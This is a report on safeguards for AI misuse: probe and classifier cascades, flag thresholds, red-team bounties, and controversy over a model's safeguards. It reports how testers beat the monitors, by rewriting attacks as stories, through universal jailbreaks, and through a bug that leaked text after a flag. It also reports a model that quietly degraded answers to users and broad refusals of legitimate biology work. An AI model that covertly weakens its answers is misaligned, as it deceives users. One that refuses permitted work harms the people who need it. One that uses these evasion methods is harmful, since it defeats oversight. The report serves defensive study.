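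The probe gets more than half the weight, even though it uses less computation, because it and the Haiku-based classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked past jailbreak attempts by the score each monitor gave them. The rankings from two separate classifiers of different sizes agreed more closely than those from the probe and the Haiku-based classifier. Both classifiers read text, while the probe reads the guarded model's internal state, so an attack that fools one classifier is more likely to fool the other classifier than the probe. Combining the two classifiers improved results modestly, while combining the probe with the Haiku-based classifier improved them much more and took less computation. The team chose the best weights for this comparison using the test data itself, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did nearly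 as well.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already noticed a similar effect when some of their cascades slightly outperformed the strongest classifier working alone, even without combining scores. The weak first stage cleared some harmless prompts that the strong classifier would have wrongly flagged, and cleared few harmful ones.

They also warn that this may not hold up against real attackers. If an attacker can reliably keep the first score low, the stronger classifier never checks their exchanges. Past attacks on other systems can't show how hard that is, so testers have to attack the cascade itself to find out.

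### Where the savings came from

Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 as a shadow deployment, meaning the monitor scored live exchanges but did not act on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives a compute figure of about 0.055, about an eighth of the first cascade's 0.43.

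The table shows the computation Cunningham and colleagues report for each system, relative to their own version of the 2025 design. The last column multiplies the original 23.7% by those ratios. It is only a rough guide, because the systems guarded different models.

| System | Relative computation | Approximate overhead on the guarded model |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% |
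| One exchange classifier | 150 | 36% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 0.8% |

The last figure is close to the 1% that Anthropic quotes. Computation fell by a factor of about 43 from the exchange classifier to the final system. That is the product of a factor of about 3 from the newer second-stage model and better software, 1.8 from the first cascade, and 8 from the probe.

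The savings in production were smaller than the laboratory results suggested. On the red-teaming data, a cascade with a probe beat the Haiku-based classifier at one hundredth of its cost, which implies that about 1% of exchanges went on to the second stage. In production, 5.5% did, which puts the cost at about one eighteenth of the Haiku-based classifier's.

The cost of a probe-led cascade rises almost in proportion to the share of exchanges sent to the second stage, which depends on what people use the model for. If a product for chemists or security engineers sent 20% of its exchanges to that stage, checking would cost nearly four times as much as in Anthropic's trial. Cost also depends on length, because the second classifier has to read the whole conversation. One escalated exchange at the end of a very long session can cost as much as hundreds of short ones.

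### Retraining only the last layer

A probe is one of several ways to reuse the guarded model's computation, and it needs the least extra compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared several of these methods on a model from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, training the monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them requests for information about biological weapons. The monitors checked only prompts, which make up the vast majority of the tokens a provider processes. A monitor can share the guarded model's computation directly when both read the same text.

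One method copies the last layer of the guarded model and retrains the copy as a classifier. The guarded model and the classifier share all the earlier layers, and the guarded model is unchanged. The table compares this method with three kinds of probe. Some of the compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the model's architecture secret.

| Monitor | Cost, as a share of the guarded model's | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
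|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of the whole prompt | 0.1% | Worse than one costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | About the same as the moving average |
| One retrained layer | 4.25% | About level with one costing 25% |

Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers brought no clear gain over retraining one. Both the retrained layer and the moving-average probe cut costs more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy when used as the first stage of a cascade. The probe was the better choice when the cost had to stay below 5% of that of running the largest model as a classifier.

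This evidence was promising but limited, since nobody had attacked these monitors directly. About 4,000 of the harmful test prompts were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous biology questions, and the other 2,500 or so came from people trying to beat a different system on different models. The researchers thought probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because a probe sits inside the model that the attacker is manipulating. Red-teamers later attacked a probe in the 2026 redesign, but it was part of a cascade, so the results do not show how well a probe would perform alone.

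### Sorting by topic first

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's 2025 monitors for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 start with a lightweight filter that checks whether the content belongs to a dangerous field, whereas Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of a jailbreak. GPT-5's filter checks whether the text is related to biology and passes only related text to a classifier that uses more compute.

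Recognizing a topic is easier than recognizing bad intent, so a small model can do it reliably. Such a filter is probably also harder to fool, because an attacker has to hide the whole subject of the conversation. But it sends every harmless biology question to the second stage. This adds little expense on a general chatbot, where few people ask about biology. On a platform for biologists, the filter would forward nearly everything and save the provider almost nothing. Cybersecurity poses the same problem, because so much ordinary programming touches on it.

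OpenAI has since built deeper cascades for a different purpose, to look for misconduct by models in its own internal traffic. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), activation probes come first, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond.

### Very long inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind has applied to requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's input, and do not check its answer.

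The main difficulty was long inputs. Gemini accepts about a million tokens at once, enough for several large codebases. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up 0.01% of an input that long. The simplest probe, which averages its score over the whole input, missed 14% of attacks in short inputs and 99% in long ones.

Using the highest score in the input keeps the signal from being diluted, but an input of a million tokens has a million chances to trigger a false alarm. One probe of this type caught every attack in the long inputs but also flagged 82% of the harmless ones. The team settled on a design that averages scores over 10 tokens at a time, giving more weight to the tokens that matter most, and then takes the highest average. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless inputs. Anthropic's averaging over 16 tokens is a similar compromise.

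Training a probe on long inputs worked about as well, but the activations were too large for the chips' memory, and moving them back and forth made training 22 times as expensive.

In Google DeepMind's cascade, the probe can clear an input, flag it outright, or pass it to a language model if the score falls in between. In Anthropic's, even a very high probe score only triggers a second check. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as its second stage, Google DeepMind's cascade did about as well as Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost. It made fewer errors, but the error bars overlap for most settings.

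These error figures also count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This weighting suits a product with few attackers, but it can hide a high rate of missed attacks. When the researchers had a model rewrite attacks as stories, their chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. They say their methods make little difference against attackers who adapt. Even so, the work informed the probes Google has since deployed in Gemini.

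### What a probe costs in a working service

Fitting a probe into a busy service takes effort that isn't reflected in the small number of arithmetic operations it adds. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured what this took in practice at Reflection AI, which built a probe for its own model, Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and reads a single layer. Unlike a linear probe, it keeps a memory that it updates with each token, so its score can depend on what came earlier in the conversation.

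The team ran Beam on four GPUs (the chips that run AI models) for 64 users at once. When the probe shared one of those chips, the service produced 4.8% less text. The typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, partly because the system holds back each token until its score is ready. Giving the probe a fifth chip of its own reduced the loss to 0.6%. But the provider then pays for 25% more chips, so output per chip falls by about a fifth. A dedicated chip is worth paying for only if it can serve many copies of the model.

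The probe was also more accurate than the three language models the team compared it with. It found 93.1% of the harmful passages in long agent sessions, while the best of the three, Kimi K3, found 72.7%. This is weaker evidence against text-based classifiers than it sounds:

- The language models were general ones working from written instructions, and nobody had trained them for the task.
- Much of the advantage lay in locating the harm. When the question was only whether a session contained anything harmful, the probe caught 94.1% and Kimi K3 caught 92.6%.
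- The thresholds allowed false alarms on about 5% of harmless sessions. With a limit of 1%, the probe found only 65% of the harmful passages.

At false-alarm rates that a popular product could live with, a second stage still looks necessary.

The software is a further obstacle. Khatri (2026), in *Undercurrent*, points out that most tools for reading activations come from interpretability research and do not run inside the systems that serve live traffic. Khatri's own open-source library does. Every provider has to choose between running a probe in line with the answer, where it can stop the next token but may slow the response, and running it alongside, where it adds no delay but reacts late. The library supports both. A provider using an in-line probe also has to decide whether the service should continue unmonitored or cut the user off if the probe fails to respond in time.

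### A new probe for every model

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, because the 2,000th number in one model's activations is unrelated to the 2,000th in another's. The probe in Anthropic's experiments read Claude Sonnet 4's activations, so the team needed a different one for the trial on Sonnet 4.5. A classifier that reads text rather than activations can be used with a new model unchanged.

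The training examples and labels can be reused for a new model, but the activations have to be recomputed. Alfano and colleagues ran more than 2 billion tokens of conversation through Beam to train their probe, including conversations that other models had produced, and would have to do so again if Beam changed substantially. Cunningham and colleagues found it faster to recompute activations during training than to store and reload them, and they could train several versions of a probe on the same activations at once. For a company that can afford to train a leading model, this is a small expense. The greater burden is rebuilding the probe, setting its threshold and testing it again before every launch, and doing the same for each older model still in service.

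Changing the rules also means retraining the probe. Alfano's team hopes to build probes that users can instruct in words, as they can with a prompted monitor, but its current probe enforces one fixed policy on cyber misuse.

Probes also require access to the model's internals. A company that builds its product on another firm's model usually sees only the text going in and out, so it has to pay the full price of a text-based monitor or rely on the provider's. Models with published weights are an exception, because anyone who runs them can read their activations. Alfano and colleagues cite an example from October 2026, when the research company Goodfire trained cyber monitors for Kimi K3, a model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

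## Choosing the threshold: false alarms and what a flag does

A classifier's threshold is the score at which the system acts. Where to set it depends on how rare real misuse is and on what happens to the person who triggers a flag.

### From scores to a threshold

Developers can cap the share of ordinary traffic a classifier flags and accept the resulting recall, or they can set a minimum recall and accept the resulting false alarms. Anthropic's researchers have mostly capped the flags. Developers can easily sample ordinary traffic to measure the flag rate, but they can't measure recall on attacks that haven't happened yet.

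Cunningham and colleagues set most of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million logged conversations with ChatGPT. This amounts to running the classifier on a large sample of WildChat, ranking the conversations by their highest score, and placing the threshold at the score that only one in a thousand exceeds. About 100 conversations lie above the threshold in a sample of 100,000, but only about ten do in a sample of 10,000, which is few enough that the true flag rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18% because of sampling error.

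Fixing the flag rate also allows fair comparisons between classifiers. Any classifier can catch more attacks by flagging more of everything, so the numbers of attacks caught are comparable only if the classifiers flag the same share of ordinary traffic. The first stage of a cascade was an exception, because a false alarm there leads only to a second check.

The 2025 system had two classifiers and therefore two thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. The classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate on WildChat conversations with several turns, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that tests for needless refusals. They could also flag at most 5% of single-message conversations. These limits were looser than the later 0.1%, but much stricter than those on the prototype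 that red-teamers had attacked. The team had built that prototype to be as robust as possible, and it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

### What the refusal rates count

The table shows how often each of the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues compared in 2026 refused queries on real traffic.

| System | Share of queries refused | Refusals per million queries |
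|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 730 |
| One exchange classifier | 0.038% | 380 |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | 360 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 0.050% | 500 |

The researchers contrast the last figure with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the two numbers measure different things, so they don't show that refusals fell almost eightfold. Sharma and colleagues counted how many more conversations ended in a refusal once they had added the classifiers. The 2026 rates count single queries, and one conversation can contain many. The looser limits of 2025 also allowed more false alarms. The 2025 test covered 5,000 conversations, so 0.38% is only 19 of them, and sampling error alone means the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.55 percentage points. The 2025 classifiers covered only chemical weapons, while the 2026 ones also covered biological,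 nuclear and radiological weapons, which would tend to raise the 2026 rate.

The first row of the table is a fairer baseline because it shows the 2025 design as Cunningham's team rebuilt it, with its own rules and thresholds. Refusals fell by about a third from that row to the last. But the final system refuses more often than either the exchange classifier or the first cascade. This may be because the probe flags harmless science questions more often than the text classifiers do.

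An average over all traffic also does not show which users get the refusals. Sharma and colleagues ran their classifiers on 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The guarded model refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the rate at which they block general traffic. At 3.4%, someone who starts 20 chemistry conversations a week has an even chance of being wrongly blocked at least once that week, while most other users would rarely be blocked.

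### Why most flags are wrong

In this invented example, a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.05%. The share of its flags that are right is:

Share right = (r · b) / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

- r is the recall, 0.95.
- b is the base rate, 100 in 10 million, or 0.00001.
- f is the false-positive rate, 0.0005.

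The classifier flags 95 of the harmful exchanges and about 5,000 of the harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, reviewing a day's flags takes about 425 hours, or a full working day for 53 people.

Better recall would barely help. Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges, only 2% of its flags would be correct. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise the share to 3.7%. The problem gets worse if ordinary use grows faster than misuse. With ten times the traffic and the same 100 harmful exchanges, reviewers would have to sort through 50,000 false flags to find the same 95 real ones.

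A second filter helps much more, as long as it makes different mistakes from the first. The table compares two versions of a filter that rechecks each flag before a person sees it. Both pass on 90% of the harmful exchanges they receive. One clears 98% of the false alarms, while the other, which tends to misjudge the same text as the classifier, clears only half.

| Setup | Right flags | False flags | Share right | Review hours a day |
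|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% | 425 |
| With a filter that clears 98% of false alarms | 86 | 100 | 46% | 15 |
| With a filter that clears 50% of false alarms | 86 | 2,500 | 3.3% | 215 |

The better filter reduces the work to what two people can do, but about nine more harmful exchanges a day go unnoticed. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. It hardly matters if the missed exchanges are spam, but it might if they explain how to grow a pathogen.

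### What a mistake costs

A blocking classifier acts at once, so a person doesn't need to review each flag. The 5,000 false alarms then fall on users, and the harm depends on what the system does to them. Banning every flagged account would ban about 50 innocent people for each guilty one, but most of them would hardly mind getting a slightly worse answer instead.

The threshold should therefore depend on the consequence. Suppose p is the probability that an exchange is harmful, M is the cost of missing a harmful exchange and F is the cost of flagging a harmless one. Letting the exchange through has an expected cost of p · M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) · F. Flagging is the better choice when:

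p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 999 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the system should refuse anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a flag instead triggers a milder response, and a wrongful flag is only a tenth as bad as a wrongful refusal, the cutoff drops to about 0.01% and the provider can justify flagging far more.

Providers cannot simply put numbers into this formula, because nobody knows how much harm a missed request about a biological weapon would do, and the classifier's score is not the same as p. Harmful examples are far more common in training data than in live traffic, so an exchange with a score of 0.9 may still be very unlikely to be harmful. But the formula helps explain why providers should choose the response and the threshold together.

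The mildest response to a flag is only to log the exchange, as Anthropic did in its December 2025 trial. Logging doesn't disrupt users, and it lets a provider measure how often a classifier would flag exchanges before its flags affect anyone. But it doesn't block any harmful answers, so it suits testing, or harms that someone can still stop later.

Refusing to answer a flagged request is the safest response, but it annoys users the most. A milder option is the fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. This works only while the weaker model is too weak to be dangerous, and the model used as the fallback keeps changing. Fable 5's flagged biology requests first went to Claude Opus 4.8, but by August they went to the newer Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic describes as less capable in biology than Fable 5. Opus 5 in turn passes flagged cybersecurity exchanges to Opus 4.8, though less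 often than Fable 5 does, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Fable 5 is the general release of a model that Anthropic also offers to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards. At launch, Fable 5's new classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic argued in the launch announcement that the coverage had to be broad because security engineers and criminals can ask the same question, and because attackers who could profit would work hard to get past the safeguards. To release the model quickly, the company accepted overly broad safeguards, especially in biology and chemistry.

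Users soon triggered the classifiers. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to Opus 4.8 the day after launch, though the same question later got a normal answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*.

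Comparing Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions with the refusal rates above requires knowing how long a session is. If flags occurred at random, a rate of 0.5% per exchange would affect about 5% of ten-exchange sessions, and a rate of 0.1% would affect about 5% of fifty-exchange sessions. But real flags cluster by subject, so a biologist would have seen them constantly while a novelist might never see one.

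Some of these flags were intentional. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifier blocks on purpose, and says Fable 5's was much larger than any earlier model's. The margin makes harmful requests less likely to slip through. It also limits what some jailbreaks achieve, because a technique that gets only slightly past the classifier may unlock only the probably harmless requests in the margin.

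In July 2026 Anthropic published the categories its cybersecurity classifiers were using:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defenses by breaking in, writing exploits | Block, until access can be limited to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
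| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, responding to an attack | Allow |

These categories affect what counts as a false alarm. If a bank hires a professional to break into its systems, the work is legal and useful, but the classifier is still correct to block the professional's request under these rules. The false-positive rate can therefore be low even when the classifier frustrates many legitimate users, because the rate counts only blocks that the provider's own rules don't call for.

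Outside pressure can also widen the margin. After Amazon's researchers reported a way past the model's safeguards, the US government placed export controls on the model on June 12, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic found that much weaker models could do what the report described, and regarded the behavior as routine defensive work that was not very dangerous. It still trained the new classifier to block the behavior, which gave programmers more false alarms. Access returned on July 1.

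### The safeguards users could not see

The launch announcement listed three areas, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety document on both models, described a fourth. This area covered work on frontier language models, such as the systems that train them or the design of AI chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well and without telling the user. The methods for weakening its answers included rewriting the prompt, adjusting the model's activations as it ran, and light retraining. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organizations, according to the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

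Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms also already banned using Claude to build competing models, but a written ban alone does little to stop the people most willing to break it.

Anthropic explained the secrecy only after the protests began, in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*. Users can probe a visible safeguard to find out what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

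Many critics objected more to the secrecy than to the restriction. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, accepted the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology as consistent and within Anthropic's rights. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling the user is itself misaligned. He also asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier and a fallback for this restriction too.

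Goldman quotes others who objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly.

Late on June 10, the day after launch, Anthropic apologized and reversed the policy. Flagged requests about frontier AI development now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers who use the model through the API get a reason for the refusal. The restriction remains; Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it entirely. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

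Anthropic's point about probing is serious. An attacker learns from every visible flag that a particular wording failed, and would learn much less from a hidden safeguard. But this is also true in cybersecurity and biology, where the possible harm is greater and Anthropic chose visible safeguards from the start.

Hiding a safeguard also makes its errors harder to find. Users can report a wrongful fallback when they see one, but if an answer is quietly weakened, they may just conclude that the model is bad at the task. Nobody outside the company could have checked whether there were really very few false positives. Researchers testing the model could have published its scores without knowing that it had been deliberately weakened.

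The estimate of 0.03% also leaves out most of the harm. An AI researcher who knows that some answers may be secretly degraded has to doubt all of them, including the great majority that Anthropic did not alter. A visible safeguard affects only the people it flags, which is a good reason to prefer one even if it raises more false alarms.

### Narrowing the biology rules

The August rewrite of the biology rules described harmless uses in detail and cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. The new rules let Fable 5 explain lab results and symptoms, teach biology, and help healthcare workers with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

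The 85% is the drop in requests the system hands over, and it doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no recall figure. The missing figure matters because there are two ways to reduce fallbacks. Raising the threshold or permitting more lets more harmless requests through, but may also let more harmful ones through. Training a classifier to tell the two apart more accurately can reduce both false alarms and missed harmful requests. Anthropic did some of each, because it now allows part of biology, almost all of which it had originally blocked on purpose, and it reports that the classifier got better at subtle distinctions. The published result does not separate the two effects.

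A few more weeks of work would have avoided many of the original blocks. Anthropic knew when it launched Fable 5 that the blocks would frustrate biologists. It says the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. That is a reasonable defense of a temporary measure, provided the company narrows the rules afterward, as Anthropic did here.

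### Exemptions for vetted users

Better training cannot solve every case, because the text of a harmless request is sometimes identical to that of a harmful one. A request to find a way into a hospital's network is legitimate if the hospital hired the user to test its security. The prompt may not mention this, and anyone could claim it, so the provider has to check who the user is.

Vetting identifies a group of users with a lower base rate of misuse. If very few verified vaccine researchers would misuse the model, nearly all the flags they trigger at the general threshold will be false alarms. The provider can raise the threshold for that group, or switch off the classifier for some subjects, and keep the strict setting for everyone else. In the invented example above, if 3,000 of the 5,000 daily false alarms came from vetted professionals, exempting them would leave 2,000. The share of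 flags that are right would rise from 1.9% to about 4.5%, assuming none of the real misuse came from the exempted group.

Anthropic first gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small number of partners that defend important software. For biology, it planned to give selected researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but to keep the cybersecurity ones so that these researchers would not also get help with hacking. The later Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field several Claude models with biology safeguards that are more permissive but still in place.

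Keeping some safeguards in place makes sense because vetting has weaknesses. It establishes who holds an account but not who is using it, so an attacker who steals an exempted account also gets its permissive settings. Vetting also requires the provider to decide whose research is legitimate. A researcher at a large drug company can easily prove where they work, but an independent scientist, or a student in a country where the provider can't check credentials, may have an equally good reason to ask and still get the weaker model.

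## Testing the classifier against people who try to get past it

A provider can set a classifier's threshold using ordinary traffic alone. But to learn how well the classifier withstands people who want to defeat it, the provider has to recruit such people, pay them, and decide what counts as success.

### How a test works

The organizers start with a short list of target questions that the guarded model should refuse. Sharma and colleagues wrote ten, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and chose ones that were safe to share. Participants look for a single prompting strategy that gets detailed answers to as many as possible, and the reward grows with the number answered.

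A model under attack often gives a reply that is vague, wrong or beside the point, so getting a reply did not by itself count as success. To set a standard, the team first had a model without safeguards answer each question. A language model turned those answers into a rubric, a list of specific points that a full answer would contain, and a second model graded each submission against it. A submission passed if it earned at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers.

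Testers use different cutoffs for calling a strategy "universal". In Anthropic's tests, a strategy had to work on every target question. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of four companies' models by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, required success on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a field. A strategy that worked on seven of eight questions would meet FAR.AI's cutoff but not Anthropic's, so figures from different testers are hard to compare.

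### The 2025 program

Anthropic ran its first large test through HackerOne, a company that organizes bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors and experienced red-teamers. About 183 were active, which the team defined as sending at least 15 queries and being blocked at least three times. The top reward was $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all. Participants had two advantages that a real attacker would not have. Anthropic told them how the system worked and, for most of the program, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed.

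The "over 3,000 hours" in the paper's abstract is the low end of an estimate. The team estimated a total of 4,720 hours from usage logs, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate using participants' self-reported hours, which may make all three numbers too high.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions at half the detail of the unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. When the team required the full detail of an unguarded answer, no report answered more than five questions, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

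Even those numbers probably overstate what the attackers achieved. Many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the grading more than in the classifiers. Either the question had changed into a more innocent one, or the answer was so long that it happened to earn rubric points. The team reran a random tenth of the program's prompts on several versions of the model, and only about 16% succeeded against a version with no safety training. The success rate fell to 14% with ordinary refusal training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers added.

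The value of getting six answers out of ten depends on the project. If every step requires a detailed answer, and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting one each time, the chance of getting through ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A similar model by Sharma and colleagues, which also allows for partial answers, suggests that classifiers could cut the help an attacker gets by orders of magnitude on projects with many steps. But their model treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker stuck on four steps could look in a textbook, ask another company's AI model, or keep trying.

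A larger reason for caution is that participants attacked the prototype, which refused about 44% of ordinary traffic and so gave attackers few ways past it.

One report at first seemed to have succeeded on every question. The output classifier had flagged the text, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, or roughly 100 words, after the flag. The team blamed the deployment rather than the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues later found that such bugs can amount to effective jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the system end to end.

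### Machine-written attacks and a public contest

Sharma and colleagues ran the automated test mentioned earlier on their more practical system, and classifiers cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The team had combined known techniques into attacks meant to get answers to ten chemical-weapons questions, and discarded any that failed even against an unguarded model. Of the remaining attacks, 5,681 used techniques the team had kept out of the training data. An attack counted as a success only if the answer covered at least a quarter of the topics in the unguarded answers, including at least two harmful ones. No single technique worked on all ten questions.

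If 4.4% of attacks succeed, the classifier would protect a single secret poorly, because someone trying such attacks at random would have an even chance of succeeding within 16 attempts. The rate is more reassuring when an attacker needs many answers for a long project. But the test used prompts fixed in advance, whereas a person who is blocked tries something else.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and challenged the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Another had a borderline one, which needed changes for some questions and parts of the answer itself for the last. Anthropic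 paid the four winners a total of $55,000.

The public system lasted less than a week, while the prototype had withstood a similar amount of work over two months. The prototype's extreme refusal rate probably explains part of the difference. The contest format also helped attackers. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a person making a weapon could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have patched a real product. The grader made some mistakes, but Anthropic found that running it again would have changed the result for only 0.26% of submissions.

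### The 2026 comparison

Cunningham and colleagues ran similar tests on the four systems described above. They counted serious vulnerabilities, meaning strategies that passed on more than five of eight questions. They then divided by the number of queries, because some systems had received far more testing than others. The last column is calculated from the counts.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries | 95% interval for the rate |
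|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| One exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

Four of the 13 strategies against the oldest system succeeded on all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending 27 hours on average. The exchange classifier had one such failure, which took 100 hours to find, and the final system had none. For the two-stage cascade, the researchers say only that no attack answered every question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. That is a harder standard for an attack to meet, so some attack may have answered every question with half the detail.

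### How little a count of one can show

The final system has the lowest rate in the table, and the researchers describe its results as the strongest of the four. But that rate is based on a single discovery, and the count could easily have been zero or three by chance.

If discoveries happen independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(k) = μᵏ · e^(−μ) / k!

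- μ is the number of discoveries to expect in a test of this size.
- k is the number that testers actually make.

The 95% interval covers the values of μ for which a count of one would not be very surprising. It runs from 0.025, where the chance of finding one or more would be 2.5%, to 5.57, where the chance of finding one or none would be 2.5%. Dividing both by 198, the number of queries in thousands, gives a range from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand. The oldest system's measured rate of 0.0187 is within this range. Since the test took an estimated 1,736 hours, the result is consistent with anything from one serious vulnerability every 310 hours to one every 69,000 hours.

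Two systems can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is fairer. The oldest and newest systems had 14 serious vulnerabilities between them, and the newest received 22% of the queries. If both were equally hard to break, there would be about a 15% chance of the newest having at most one of the 14, so the evidence of an improvement is weak.

Pooling the three newer systems gives a clearer result. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to these systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the oldest. If there were no real difference, a split at least this favorable to the newer systems would happen about 4.5% of the time. Reading the question and answer together probably helped, since all three newer systems do it, but the counts are not enough to tell which of the three is the most robust.

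The true uncertainty is wider than these calculations suggest. Discoveries are not independent, because a participant who finds one weakness can often turn it into several reports. Queries also vary in quality, and a thousand careless ones lower the discovery rate without testing the classifier much.

Discovery times have a similar problem. The researchers note that the final system's only vulnerability took 30 hours to find, while each of the other three systems had at least one that was found sooner. But the shortest of 13 discovery times will usually be lower than a single discovery time, even if the systems are equally strong.

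### Changed questions, changed rewards

Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems. It replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their rubrics, as practice. It raised the top reward to $35,000, with a bonus for more detailed answers, and shifted money from narrow attacks to universal ones. Participants no longer had to spend credits to send queries.

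Attackers had better practice material and more money to gain against the later systems, which should have made those systems look worse, so their improvement may be larger than it appears. Other changes could have made them look better. The new questions may have been harder, and difficulty made a large difference in 2025, when attackers got past the defenses on the easiest question in more than 30 reports and on the hardest in only four. Lower rewards for narrow attacks may have discouraged people from reporting a strategy that worked on six questions, even though it would have counted as serious. Free queries may have encouraged people to send more of them, which lowers the rate.

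A more important qualification, given in a footnote, is that experts outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty program's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists. The same caution applies to the final system, for which Anthropic reported in January 2026 that nobody had yet found one.

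### Whether a higher price is enough

The companies that build these safeguards do not claim they are unbreakable. In its post on Fable 5's return, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. OpenAI wrote in its safety document for GPT-5.6, quoted in *GPT-5.6 The System Card*, that "no single safeguard is sufficient against determined or adaptive misuse". People disagree about how much protection an imperfect safeguard gives.

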